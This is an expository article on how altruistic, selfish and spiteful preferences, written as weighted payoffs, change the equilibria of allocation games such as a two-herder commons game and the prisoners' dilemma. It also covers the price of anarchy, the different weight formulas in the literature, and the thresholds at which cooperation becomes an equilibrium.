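# Altruism as weighted payoffs: how selfish and altruistic players change the equilibria of allocation games

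## Allocation games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. In an allocation game, these choices determine how much of something limited each participant gets, or how much of a cost each one bears. Examples include herders grazing animals on a shared pasture, drivers choosing a road at rush hour, bidders in an auction, and villages splitting the bill for a bridge. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, animals or computer programs.

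Textbooks usually begin with selfish players, who care only about their own payoffs. Real people often behave differently. In the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which selfishness leaves both players worse off, around a fifth or more of experimental subjects cooperate even when they play only once, according to CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*. Researchers have therefore also studied altruistic players, who value other players' gains (though usually less than their own), and spiteful players, who count those gains as losses. Altruism does not always lead to better outcomes. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) proved in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that in some kinds of game, the worst outcome in which players can get stuck gets worse as they become more altruistic.

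### Two herders on one pasture

In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) bases a game on the ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay on the "tragedy of the commons". Two herders share a meadow that can feed only a certain number of animals well in a season. Each can keep a small herd, which is half that number, or a large one, which is as many animals as will sell at a profit. They choose independently and cannot sign a binding contract. The table below shows their profits, with the first herder's profit first in each cell.

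| | Second herder: small | Second herder: large |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder: small** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **First herder: large** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are material payoffs, meaning what each player gets from the outcome itself, before counting any concern for others. Here they are units of profit, and in other games they are money, time, food or offspring.

A player's best reply is the choice that is best for it, given what the others do. If the second herder keeps a small herd, the first earns 10 with a small herd and 11 with a large one. If the second keeps a large herd, the first loses 1 with a small herd and breaks even with a large one. A selfish herder's best reply is therefore the large herd either way, and the same holds for the second herder.

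A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest an announcement test: have all the players announce their choices at once and see whether anybody wants to reconsider. If two selfish herders announced small herds, both would reconsider, because either could raise its payoff from 10 to 11 by switching alone to a large herd. If they announced large herds, neither would reconsider, because switching alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. Two large herds are the only equilibrium for selfish herders.

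Players can also choose at random, as a poker player might when deciding whether to bluff. A pure strategy is one definite choice, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available choice. A player is willing to randomise only between options with the same average payoff. In the herders' game, the large herd always earns exactly 1 more than the small one, so any chance of keeping a small herd lowers a herder's average payoff.

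Changing one payoff adds two equilibria. Suppose a herder with a large herd earns 9 instead of 11 when the neighbour's herd is small, perhaps because thin animals sell badly. Two small herds are now an equilibrium, since neither herder would give up 10 for 9, and two large herds still are. In the third, mixed equilibrium, each herder chooses a herd size by tossing a fair coin. Against such a neighbour, a small herd earns 10 or −1 and a large herd earns 9 or 0. Both average 4.5, so neither herder gains by choosing differently.

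Game theorists call this variant an assurance game, because restraint is each player's best choice as long as they can count on the other's restraint. In *Institutions Matter*, Cole and Grossman (2008) argue that a properly modelled herder problem looks more like this than like a prisoners' dilemma. Their objection is a fair warning about all such examples, because the conclusions depend on the payoffs, which have to be established for a real pasture. Ostrom's table is still more useful for studying altruism, because selfish players have no good equilibrium in it.

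Holt and Roth give several reasons to care about equilibria. If the advice given to a group of players is not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better to ignore it if the others follow it. Players who keep adjusting to one another may settle at an equilibrium, and an agreement that is an equilibrium needs no outside enforcement. Equilibrium has a mixed record in predicting behaviour, since play converges on it quickly in some experiments and stays far from it in others.

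### Why selfish herders miss the optimum

Welfare is the sum of the players' material payoffs. In the herders' game it is 20 when both keep small herds, 10 when one does, and 0 when neither does. An optimum is a combination of choices with the highest possible welfare, here two small herds. Selfish herders end up with the worst of the four outcomes, and each would be better off if both kept small herds.

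The reason is the externality, the effect of one player's choice on the material payoffs of others. A herder who switches from a small herd to a large one gains 1, while the neighbour loses 11, going from 10 to −1 or from 11 to 0. Each switch therefore reduces welfare by 10. A selfish herder ignores the neighbour's loss, so both switch and end up with a payoff of 0.

A choice that raises a player's own payoff can also have a positive externality. CORE Econ's *Best responses in the rice–cassava game* describes two farmers, Anil and Bala, who sell in the same market. If both grow rice, they flood the market and earn 4 each. If Anil switches to cassava, which suits his land about as well, both earn 6, so selfishness does no harm in this case.

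### Where such games turn up

Perhaps the simplest relative of the herders' problem is the contribution dilemma. CORE Econ gives the example of four farmers who can each pay $10 towards a shared irrigation project, where every $10 raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. A farmer who pays loses $2 on that contribution, while the other three gain $24 in total. Each farmer gains $22 if all four pay and nothing if nobody does.

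In other games, users share one divisible resource, such as a fishing ground or a water supply, and each takes as much as they like. Ostrom's table simplifies this case to two herd sizes. In American University's *Managing a Commons*, each herder can keep any number of animals, and the profit per animal falls steadily as the total herd grows. Two selfish herders then keep a third more animals in total than would maximise their joint profit.

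In an auction, say of a house, each player chooses how much to bid, and one player gets the whole house. A bid can affect rivals by taking the house from them or by raising the price they pay for it.

In a congestion game, each player picks one or more resources, such as roads or computer servers, and each resource becomes slower or costlier as more players use it. *The Price of Anarchy* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) describes 200 commuters who can take either of two routes. On each route, one stretch takes 20 minutes whatever the traffic, and the other takes a tenth of a minute per driver. The commuters split evenly and need 30 minutes each. Then the city builds an instant link between the routes, which lets a driver combine the two stretches that depend on traffic. Each driver is tempted to do so, and once all of them do, the journey takes 40 minutes. No single driver can shorten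 it by going back to an old route.

Some facilities become cheaper to use when more people use them, because the users split a fixed cost. One example is a group of villages deciding which of several possible roads to build. Each new user helps the existing users by reducing their share of the cost, unlike on a congested road, where each new user harms the others.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

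Two ratios compare equilibria with the optimum. In games about costs, welfare is measured by total cost, and lower is better. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the optimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium is as good as the optimum. For the commuters with the new link, the price of anarchy is 40/30, or 4/3.

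The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ widely. Suppose ten travellers must choose between a road that costs 1 to build and one that costs 10, and the users of each road split its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive road, each pays 1. A traveller who switched to the cheap road would pay its full cost of 1 alone, so nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium costs 10 in total, while the optimum costs 1, so the price of anarchy is 10. If all ten use the cheap road, nobody gains by switching either, and because this equilibrium is also the optimum, the price of stability is 1.

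Sometimes even the best equilibrium is much more expensive than the optimum. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues give an example that can be worked through with three players and round numbers. A shared line costs 61, split equally among its users, and the players' private lines cost 60, 30 and 20. If all three share, each pays just over 20, so the third player switches to the private line at 20. The other two would then pay 30.50 each, so the second switches to the line at 30. The first would have to pay the full 61 and takes the line at 60. The total is now 110 instead of 61, which makes the price of stability about 1.8. They interpret this ratio as the measure for a planner who can propose a solution but cannot force anyone to keep to it. The price of anarchy suits situations in which nobody proposes a solution.

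Both ratios can change even when the players' incentives do not. For games about payoffs, Chen and colleagues invert the fraction, dividing the welfare of the optimum by that of the equilibrium. In the herders' game this means dividing 20 by 0. A fixed subsidy of 10 for each herder makes the ratio 40/20, or 2, and a subsidy of 100 makes it 1.1, though neither changes any herder's best reply. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, found the same sensitivity in congestion games with only two players. They also showed that the equilibria behind the best-known worst-case figures in congestion games are unstable: players who learn by gradual adjustment reach them from almost no starting point. A high price of anarchy therefore shows how bad the outcome could be, but is little guide to how likely that outcome is.

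### What a player gets and what a player maximises

So far the herders have wanted only profit, but a player in equilibrium can have any ranking of the outcomes, as long as it does as well as it can by that ranking. CORE Econ notes that Nash's proof that equilibria exist holds for players with any goals, including altruistic and spiteful ones.

*Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000) distinguishes a "game protocol", which consists of the rules of an interaction and its material consequences, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences. Weibull's example is a form of the ultimatum experiment. A proposer offers either an even split of a sum of money or a split of 90% to 10% in the proposer's own favour. The responder may reject the uneven offer, in which case both get nothing. If both players are selfish, the proposer makes the uneven offer and the responder accepts it, because 10%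 is better than nothing. In laboratories, many responders refuse small shares and many proposers offer sizable ones, which experimenters at first took as evidence against equilibrium theory. Weibull argues that the experiments refuted several assumptions taken together, including the assumption that people want only money. The same protocol is compatible with as many as 36 different games, depending on how each player ranks the three possible outcomes.

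The altruist in an allocation game is one such case. An altruist still maximises something, namely a weighted payoff: its own material payoff plus the others' material payoffs multiplied by a weight, written α. Suppose both herders count a unit of the other's profit as worth half a unit of their own. The pasture, the animals and the profits are what they were, but the herders now choose by these numbers:

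| | Second herder: small | Second herder: large |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder: small** | 15, 15 | 4.5, 10.5 |
| **First herder: large** | 10.5, 4.5 | 0, 0 |

The small herd is now the best reply to both a small herd (15 against 10.5) and a large one (4.5 against 0), so two small herds are the only equilibrium. Altruism changes the payoffs in the game, but the definition of equilibrium stays the same.

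Changing the rules is another remedy, and it can work even when players are selfish. Ostrom recounts that about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had been quarrelling violently over the best spots. They agreed to draw lots for named sites each September and move along by one site every day. A fisher who strays into someone else's good site meets its rightful user there, so cheating brings little gain. The fishers did not have to care more about each other, because the new rules changed their material payoffs.

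If only one of the herders is an altruist, the altruist keeps a small herd and makes a profit of −1, while the selfish neighbour keeps a large herd and makes 11. CORE Econ's *Social preferences* shows the same pattern with two farmers and a pesticide that pollutes their shared water. The altruist, who doesn't use the pesticide, earns 1, and the selfish neighbour, who does, earns 4. Keeping a small herd is still the altruistic herder's best choice, because the herder's own weighted payoff is 4.5 for this outcome and would be 0 if both herds were large.

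Chen and colleagues measure efficiency by the original costs and leave out the altruistic part, arguing that the performance of a system does not depend on how its members perceive it. The herders' tables support this choice. Two small herds yield a total profit of 20, but the weighted payoffs in the same cell add up to 30. Judged by the weighted total, altruism would seem to have improved the pasture by half, even if the herders had kept small herds all along. The distortion is worse with one altruist and one selfish herder, because the weighted total counts the selfish herder's profit one and a half times and the altruist's only once. Moving a unit of profit from the altruist to the selfish herder would then count as an improvement.

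Material welfare does not count the satisfaction an altruist takes in a neighbour's good year, but it lets us compare the same pasture under selfish, altruistic and spiteful herders on a single scale.

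## How altruism is written as a weight

The idea of giving another person's gain a fraction of the weight of one's own is older than game theory. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed it in his 1881 book *Mathematical Psychics*. Moral philosophers of the time distinguished egoists, who pursue their own happiness, from utilitarians, who pursue everyone's equally. Edgeworth thought there were any number of positions in between, in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction".

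The symbol for this fraction comes from a footnote about two traders, X and Y, whose own utilities (how well off each one is) are P and Π. If X sympathises with Y, X maximises P + λΠ instead of P, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Y has a separate coefficient, μ, so one trader can care more than the other.

Edgeworth noticed that sympathy narrows the range of possible bargains. Two selfish traders can settle anywhere that neither can gain without the other losing, and some of those settlements are very lopsided. If both coefficients are one half, Y agrees to a change that gives X one unit and takes a third of a unit from Y, because half of X's gain outweighs Y's loss. The traders can then settle only where giving either of them one more unit would take at least half a unit from the other. With both coefficients at 1, they settle where their total utility is greatest.

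In an appendix, Edgeworth let the fraction shrink as the "social distance" between two people grew. He also hoped physiologists would find the material cause of sympathy in the brain, according to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025).

### One weight, six formulas

A century later, the economist John Ledyard suggested a similar model in a 1995 survey of experiments on public goods. Chen and colleagues credit him with perhaps the first published version of the model they use, although Edgeworth's footnote is much older. Computer scientists took up the model in the late 2000s to study how altruism affects the price of anarchy. By then researchers were writing the weight in several ways, so the same number can mean different things in different papers.

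Chen and colleagues write the weighted payoff as (1 − α) times the player's own payoff plus α times welfare. Welfare includes the player's own payoff, so that payoff has a total weight of (1 − α) + α = 1, and the formula is the same as adding α times the others' payoffs to the player's own. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses both forms and identifies the weight with Edgeworth's coefficient.

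Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer built on Ledyard in a 2014 paper, which Rothe (2021) surveys in *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest*. Their model adds a fraction β of social welfare to each player's own payoff, so the player's own payoff has weight 1 + β and every other player's has weight β. Chen and colleagues compare their own model with one by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, which gives weight 1 − ξ to the player's own payoff and ξ to the others'.

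Psychologists who study "social value orientation" describe altruism with an angle. They plot a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and another person's on the vertical axis, and the angle φ gives the direction in which the first person would most like to move. Someone at 0° is selfish, someone at 45° counts both people equally, and someone at 90° counts only the other. Player i can also have a separate weight w_ij for each other player j.

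Multiplying all of a player's weighted payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change what the player chooses. Dividing a formula by the weight on the player's own payoff therefore converts it to α. The table does this for the herders with a weight of one half. Its last two columns give the first herder's score for keeping a small herd and for switching to a large one when the neighbour's herd is small.

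| What player i maximises | α equals | Setting for α = 1/2 | Small herd | Large herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_i + α × (others' payoffs) | α | α = 1/2 | 15 | 10.5 |
| (1 − α) × π_i + α × welfare | α | α = 1/2 | 15 | 10.5 |
| π_i + β × welfare | β/(1 + β) | β = 1 | 30 | 21 |
| (1 − ξ) × π_i + ξ × (others' payoffs) | ξ/(1 − ξ) | ξ = 1/3 | 10 | 7 |
| cos φ × π_i + sin φ × π_j | tan φ | φ ≈ 26.6° | 13.4 | 9.4 |
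| π_i + the sum of w_ij × π_j | w_ij, if equal for all j | every w_ij = 1/2 | 15 | 10.5 |

The scores differ, but the ratio of the small herd's score to the large herd's is always 10 to 7. Mistakes arise when a reader carries a number from one formula to another. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1/2 in Chen and colleagues' formula, 1/3 in Apt and Schäfer's, and 1 in Caragiannis and colleagues'. Every finite β gives an α below 1, while any ξ above one half gives an α above 1, which describes a player who values others' payoffs more than its own.

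Some researchers average the others' payoffs instead of adding them up. Dubey and Tauman (2017), in *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, put a weight c on a player's own payoff and 1 − c on the average of the others'. When c = 1/2, α (the weight on each other player's payoff relative to the player's own) is 1 with two players and 1/9 with ten, because the other half of the weight is split among nine people.

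The meaning of "pure altruism" also varies between papers. For Chen and colleagues, it means α = 1, so that everyone counts the same. Dubey and Tauman call a player "altruistic" who values only the opponent's payoff, and "balanced" one who counts both payoffs equally. They conclude that players do best on a middle path between selfishness and altruism, but this doesn't contradict praise of pure altruism in Chen and colleagues' sense, because the middle path is α = 1. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), "pure altruism" is the name of the weight itself, whatever its size.

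*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) uses "pure altruist" for someone motivated by how well others do rather than by the enjoyment of giving. Economists usually model that enjoyment as a bonus for the act of giving, which can reward a gift even when it does the recipient little good. A weight on the recipient's payoff rewards a gift only for the good it does the recipient.

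### Separate weights, and players too small to matter

Most of the theory gives each player a single weight that applies to all the others. Separate weights are more realistic, since few people care about strangers as much as about their children. In *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) and *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017), the same player can be altruistic towards one neighbour, spiteful towards another and neutral towards a third. The online essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives the example of a mother who puts a weight of 1/2 on her partner and on each child, and 1/10,000 on everyone else.

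Uneven weights can lead a group to agree on something that harms it. In an example from the same essay, two parents are deciding whether to buy their child a toy that is worth 10 to the child and costs each parent 9. Each parent puts a weight of 1 on the child and 0 on the other parent, so each sees a gain of 10 − 9 = 1 and agrees to buy it. Total welfare falls by 8, because each parent ignores what the other pays. If the parents also put a weight of 1 on each other, both would see the loss of 8 and refuse.

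Models of large road networks often treat each driver as infinitely small, with no effect on anyone else's journey, so a weight on the others' total delay would change nothing. Milchtaich, following work by Po-An Chen and David Kempe, solves this by weighting the marginal effect instead, meaning the rate at which the others' total delay rises as traffic is added. If the travel time on a stretch of road is a tenth of a minute multiplied by the number of drivers, 100 drivers each need 10 minutes. One more would delay each of them by a tenth of a minute, or 10 minutes in total. A driver with weight α therefore treats the stretch as if it took 10 + 10α minutes.

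### Caring about how others feel

Altruists may care about more than each other's profits. If the neighbour is also an altruist, part of the neighbour's happiness comes from the first herder's profit, and the first herder could count that too. Simon and colleagues borrow an example from David Bell and Ralph Keeney about a couple at dinner. If she enjoys her meal, he is happier, which makes her happier, and so on without end. Bell and Keeney objected that this counts the same pleasure twice, and argued that an altruist should count only the other person's own enjoyment of the meal. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the two equations for the couple's happiness together instead of following the loop.

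For two players who each put a weight β on the other's utility, the equations are:

u_1 = π_1 + β × u_2

u_2 = π_2 + β × u_1

Suppose each player's utility is their own material payoff plus β times the other's utility, so u_1 = π_1 + β × u_2 and u_2 = π_2 + β × u_1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u_1 = π_1 + β × π_2 + β² × u_1, and so u_1 = (π_1 + β × π_2)/(1 − β²). If β is between 0 and 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect the player's choices. The player therefore behaves like one who puts a weight of β on the other's material payoff.

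With more players the loop does matter. Let U be the sum of all n players' utilities. Each player has u_i = π_i + β × (U − u_i), which rearranges to (1 + β) × u_i = π_i + β × U. Adding this up over all players gives U = welfare/(1 − (n − 1)β). Putting that value of U back into the equation shows that each player maximises its own payoff plus β/(1 − (n − 1)β) times welfare. By the conversion in the table, this means

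α = β/(1 − (n − 2)β).

In a group of five, a weight of 0.2 on every other person's utility works like a weight of 0.5 on their payoffs. The equivalent weight on payoffs is larger because a player values another person's gain directly and also values the pleasure the other three take in it.

The solution makes sense only if (n − 1)β is below 1. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) shows what goes wrong otherwise, using two players who each have a payoff of 1 and put a weight of 2 on the other's utility. If each player keeps updating their utility in response to the other's, both utilities rise from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. The equations still have a solution, in which both utilities are −1. This would mean that two people who have done well and care about each other are miserable, and Jamison rejects the solution as unreasonable.

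Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such systems in general give each person a unique utility over allocations. He used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row combined. In the equations above, the coefficient on a player's own utility is 1 and those on the others' utilities add up to (n − 1)β, which gives the condition (n − 1)β < 1. As (n − 1)β approaches 1, α approaches 1 from below, so mutual care of this kind can bring players close to full altruism but never past it.

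One of Jamison's results depends on how utilities are scaled. The altruists in that paper put a weight of one half on their own payoff and one half on the other player's utility. In a prisoners' dilemma, such a player is more willing to cooperate with a selfish partner than with a fellow altruist. Jamison attributes this to the comfort a betrayed altruist takes in the betrayer's gain. The weight α is 1 towards a selfish partner but 1/2 towards an altruist, because an altruist's utility includes only half of their own payoff. The difference disappears if altruists count their own payoff in full, as in the equations above, because α then equals the player's own β whatever the partner's β is.

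### What a fixed weight assumes

Adding a fraction of another person's payoff to one's own makes sense only if the two payoffs are on the same scale. Edgeworth assumed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice counts the same for everyone. Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare happiness between people. Dubey and Tauman answer that people often imagine themselves in someone else's position, and add that altruism would be hard to define if one could rescale each player's payoffs separately.

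Money, time and offspring have natural units, though the choice of unit still affects the weight. Jamison proves that players' preferences stay the same if everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to anyone's payoffs. Multiplying only one player's payoffs can change those preferences. If the first herder's profit were recorded in dollars and the second's in cents, a first herder who put a weight of 1/2 on the second's profit would value the second's cent at half of his own dollar.

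Even with a common unit, the weight that a gift implies depends on what the payoffs measure. Suppose someone considers giving $100 to a person who is a hundred times poorer. If payoffs are dollars, the recipient gains exactly what the donor loses, so the donor gives only if α is above 1, meaning they value the recipient's payoff more than their own. The essay on caring measures payoffs by the logarithm of wealth, which makes an extra dollar worth less to a richer person. The recipient then gains about a hundred times what the donor loses, so any α above about 1/100 is enough.

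A fixed weight also makes choices all-or-nothing when a player can transfer money at a constant rate. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum, such as $10, with another player who has no say. Each dollar given away lowers the giver's own payoff by one unit and is worth α to them, so they keep everything if α is below 1 and give everything away if α is above 1. Jamison points out that no linear model makes an intermediate split the best choice, but a player who maximises the product of the two payoffs divides the money evenly.

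Milchtaich defends the linear form as a good approximation when someone cares only a little about others and their utility changes smoothly with everyone's payoffs. The weight is how much they value a small gain for someone else relative to an equal gain for themselves. The approximation fails when utility has a kink, as it does for people who care whether they have more or less than others.

### Who is ahead, and who meant well

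An altruist with a fixed weight values a neighbour's extra dollar equally whether the neighbour is rich or poor, and whether the neighbour has been kind or cruel. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequality aversion that drops the first of these features. For two players, their formula is

u_i = π_i − e × max(π_j − π_i, 0) − g × max(π_i − π_j, 0).

The parameter e, often called envy, measures the dislike of being behind, and g, often called guilt, measures the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that g is below 1 and no greater than e. In larger groups, they average the comparisons over all the other players.

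An inequality-averse player in effect has two weights, one when ahead and one when behind. A player who is ahead maximises (1 − g) × π_i + g × π_j, so α = g/(1 − g). For a player who is behind, α = −e/(1 + e). With g = 1/3 and e = 1/2, the player is altruistic when ahead (α = 1/2) and spiteful when behind (α = −1/3).

This changes the result in the herders' game. If the neighbour keeps a small herd, a small herd is worth 10 to the herder and a large one is worth 7 (11 minus a third of the payoff gap of 12), so the herder keeps a small herd. If the neighbour keeps a large herd, a small herd is worth −7 (−1 minus half the gap) and a large one is worth 0, so the herder keeps a large herd. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to keep small herds, and also for both to keep large herds. Under a fixed α of 1/2, the small herd was the best reply to either choice, because the herder was willing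 to be exploited.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a more flexible formula in 2002. For two players it is

u_i = (1 − w) × π_i + w × π_j,

where w takes one value, ρ, when player i is ahead and another, σ, when player i is behind. If the other player has misbehaved, w falls by a further amount θ. Fixed altruism is the case where ρ and σ are equal and θ is zero, and inequality aversion is the case where ρ is positive and σ negative. For larger groups, they let a player value its own payoff, welfare, and the payoff of whoever is worst off. If the worst-off person gets no special weight, this turns into the formula of Chen and colleagues.

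Rabin had already gone further in 1993, with a model in which players care about each other's intentions. The rule is

u_i = π_i + (j's kindness to i) × (1 + i's kindness to j).

Kindness is a number between −1 and 1/2. It is the payoff a player gives the other minus a fair reference payoff, divided by the range of possible payoffs. The reference payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the other could receive in an efficient outcome. Because kindness depends on what a player thought their choice would do, player i has to estimate j's kindness from beliefs about j's choice and about what j expected i to do. Player i then gains from matching j's apparent kindness or unkindness.

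In the herders' game, a small herd has a kindness of 1/2 and a large one −1/2. If both herders keep small herds, each herder's payoff is 10 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 10.75. Switching alone to a large herd gives 11 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 11.25, so a herder would switch. If the herders record the same profits in units ten times as large, keeping the small herd gives 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and switching gives 1.1 + 0.25 = 1.35, so two small herds become an equilibrium. Two large herds are an equilibrium in both cases, since each herder repays unkindness with unkindness.

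Changing the units can be read as changing the stakes, with people returning favours when it costs them little money and stopping when it costs them a lot. The dependence on units also makes the model hard to apply, because a researcher must decide how much money one unit of kindness is worth. With a fixed α, the researcher doesn't have to decide this as long as everyone's payoffs share a unit. David Levine's 1998 model is a compromise that keeps the linear form but lets a player's weight depend on how altruistic the other player is.

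### Altruism without a numerical weight

Some researchers leave out the number and rank whose interests come first. Rothe surveys this approach in games where players sort themselves into groups, or coalitions. In a model by Nhan-Tam Nguyen and colleagues, each player regards every other player as a friend or an enemy. A player's own preference is for the coalition with more friends, or with fewer enemies if the number of friends is the same. Three degrees of altruism build on this:

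- A *selfish-first* player follows its own preference and consults its friends in the coalitions only to break ties.
- An *equal-treatment* player averages its own utility with that of its friends.
- An *altruistic-treatment* player goes by its friends' average utility and consults its own preference only to break ties.

Roughly, a selfish-first player puts a tiny weight on its friends' payoffs, an equal-treatment player a weight of 1, and an altruistic-treatment player an enormous weight. Suppose four people stand in a line, and each is friends only with those next to them. Person 1 can join persons 2 and 3, or persons 2 and 4. Both groups contain one friend and one enemy of person 1, so a purely selfish player would be indifferent between them. A selfish-first player chooses the group with person 3, because person 2 is friends with person 3 but not with person 4.

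In this model, players ignore friends in other coalitions. If person 1 stays alone, person 1 doesn't care whether person 2 is with a friend or an enemy. Anna Maria Kerkmann and Rothe extended the definitions in 2020 so that players care about their friends wherever they are.

A second alternative keeps the players' payoffs unchanged but replaces the Nash equilibrium with the Berge equilibrium, which goes back to a 1957 book by the mathematician Claude Berge. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players' choices together give each player the highest payoff they can, given that player's own choice.

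Two small herds are a Berge equilibrium, because a herder with a small herd earns 10 if the neighbour's herd is small and −1 if it is large. Two large herds are not a Berge equilibrium, because either herder would earn 11 instead of 0 if the neighbour cut back. With two players, Berge equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a game in which each player puts a weight of 1 on the other's payoff and 0 on their own.

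With three or more players, this link no longer holds, because one player's choice may have to maximize several other players' payoffs at once. Suppose Ann decides whether Ben or Carl gets a house. Each man's payoff is highest only if he gets it, so there is no Berge equilibrium. If Ann instead puts a positive weight on each of their payoffs, she gives the house to the one whose weighted payoff from it is higher, or to either one if they tie.

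Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, found a more general problem. They imagine a planner who doesn't know what people prefer and wants to set up rules, such as a voting procedure, that turn the messages people send into an outcome. The planner wants the equilibrium outcomes to be exactly the good ones, whatever people's preferences turn out to be.

One test case is the king-maker rule, in which the first person names one of the others as king and the king chooses the outcome. The rule selects the favourites of everyone except the king-maker. With at least three selfish players, a planner can achieve exactly these outcomes, but the planner cannot do this with Berge players. Suppose the options are a, b and c. The first person likes b least, the second likes a most, and the third likes b most and a least. The planner then needs one equilibrium that leads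 to a and another that leads to b.

Now suppose the first person sends their message from the equilibrium that leads to b. By the definition of a Berge equilibrium, no messages from the others can then get the first person anything better than b. Since b is their last choice, the outcome must be b. By the same reasoning, if the third person sends their message from the equilibrium that leads to a, the outcome must be a. Both people can send these messages at once, but the outcome can't be both a and b, so no set of rules can work.

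Savva and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. If people may rank the options in any strict order, the only efficient rules that a planner can implement with Berge players are dictatorships, which always pick one particular person's favourite. Rules that work with Berge players also work with selfish ones, but many rules work only with selfish players. The theorem applies only to Berge equilibrium. Savva and colleagues cite mostly encouraging results for models in which altruism is part of people's preferences. For example, Serkan Kucuksenel found in 2012 that more altruism tends to bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level.

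## How large a weight makes cooperation an equilibrium

With a weight of one half, both herders keep small herds, but any α above 1/11 would be enough. A herder who cuts back from a large herd to a small one gives up 1 in profit and adds 11 to the neighbour's. In other games, the threshold is likewise the payoff a player gives up by making a choice, divided by the payoff that choice brings the others.

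### Two thresholds in the prisoners' dilemma

Game theorists write the payoffs of a prisoners' dilemma as T > R > P > S. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). For the herders, T is 11, R is 10, P is 0 and S is −1.

Suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating then has a weighted payoff of R + αR, and defecting has one of T + αS. Cooperating is a best reply if

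α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

If the other player defects, cooperating is worth S + αT and defecting is worth P + αP. Cooperating is then a best reply if

α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

In each fraction, the numerator is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what the other player gains from it. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* links the numerators to two motives for defecting, greed (T − R, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (P − S, the loss from being exploited). If players put their weights on the logarithms of payoffs, as in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), the first threshold has the same form, with each payoff replaced by its logarithm.

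The two thresholds usually differ, and their order determines which equilibria exist for weights between them. The table compares two dilemmas in which both players have the same weight.

| | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | T, R, P, S = 5, 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold against a cooperator** | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| **Threshold against a defector** | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| **Equilibrium if α is below 1/4** | Both defect | Both defect |
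| **Equilibria if α is between 1/4 and 2/3** | One cooperates and the other defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| **Equilibrium if α is above 2/3** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

In the first game, greed (5 − 3 = 2) is greater than fear (1 − 0 = 1). With α = 1/2, a player facing a cooperator gets a weighted payoff of 4.5 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it defects. Facing a defector, it gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so it cooperates. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one player defects and earns a material payoff of 5 while the other cooperates and earns 0. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns a material payoff of about 2.6 on average.

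In the second game, fear (2) is greater than greed (1). With α = 1/2, a player facing a cooperator gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 2.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Each player does better by matching the other, so altruism has turned the dilemma into an assurance game. A player cooperates if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability at least 1/3. Players who are unsure of each other's weights may therefore end up either both cooperating or both defecting, since both outcomes are equilibria.

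Raising R lowers the first threshold and does not change the second. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* cites an experiment by Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. As they raised R from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the threshold against a cooperator fell from 2 to 1, 1/2 and 1/5, and the share of people cooperating rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The rise is consistent with weights that vary from person to person, though people who like to return favours would probably respond the same way.

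### An altruist with a selfish partner

A selfish player always defects, so only the second threshold matters to an altruist paired with one. In the first game that threshold is 1/4, so an altruist with α = 1/2 cooperates. The altruist's material payoff is then 0 and the selfish player's is 5, whereas two selfish players would earn 1 each. Replacing one selfish player with an altruist therefore raises welfare from 2 to 5, with the remaining selfish player gaining 4 and the altruist losing 1.

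In the second game, the same altruist defects against a selfish partner, because its weight of 1/2 is below the 2/3 needed to cooperate with a defector. Both earn 2, as two selfish players would. The altruist would have cooperated with a partner who cooperated.

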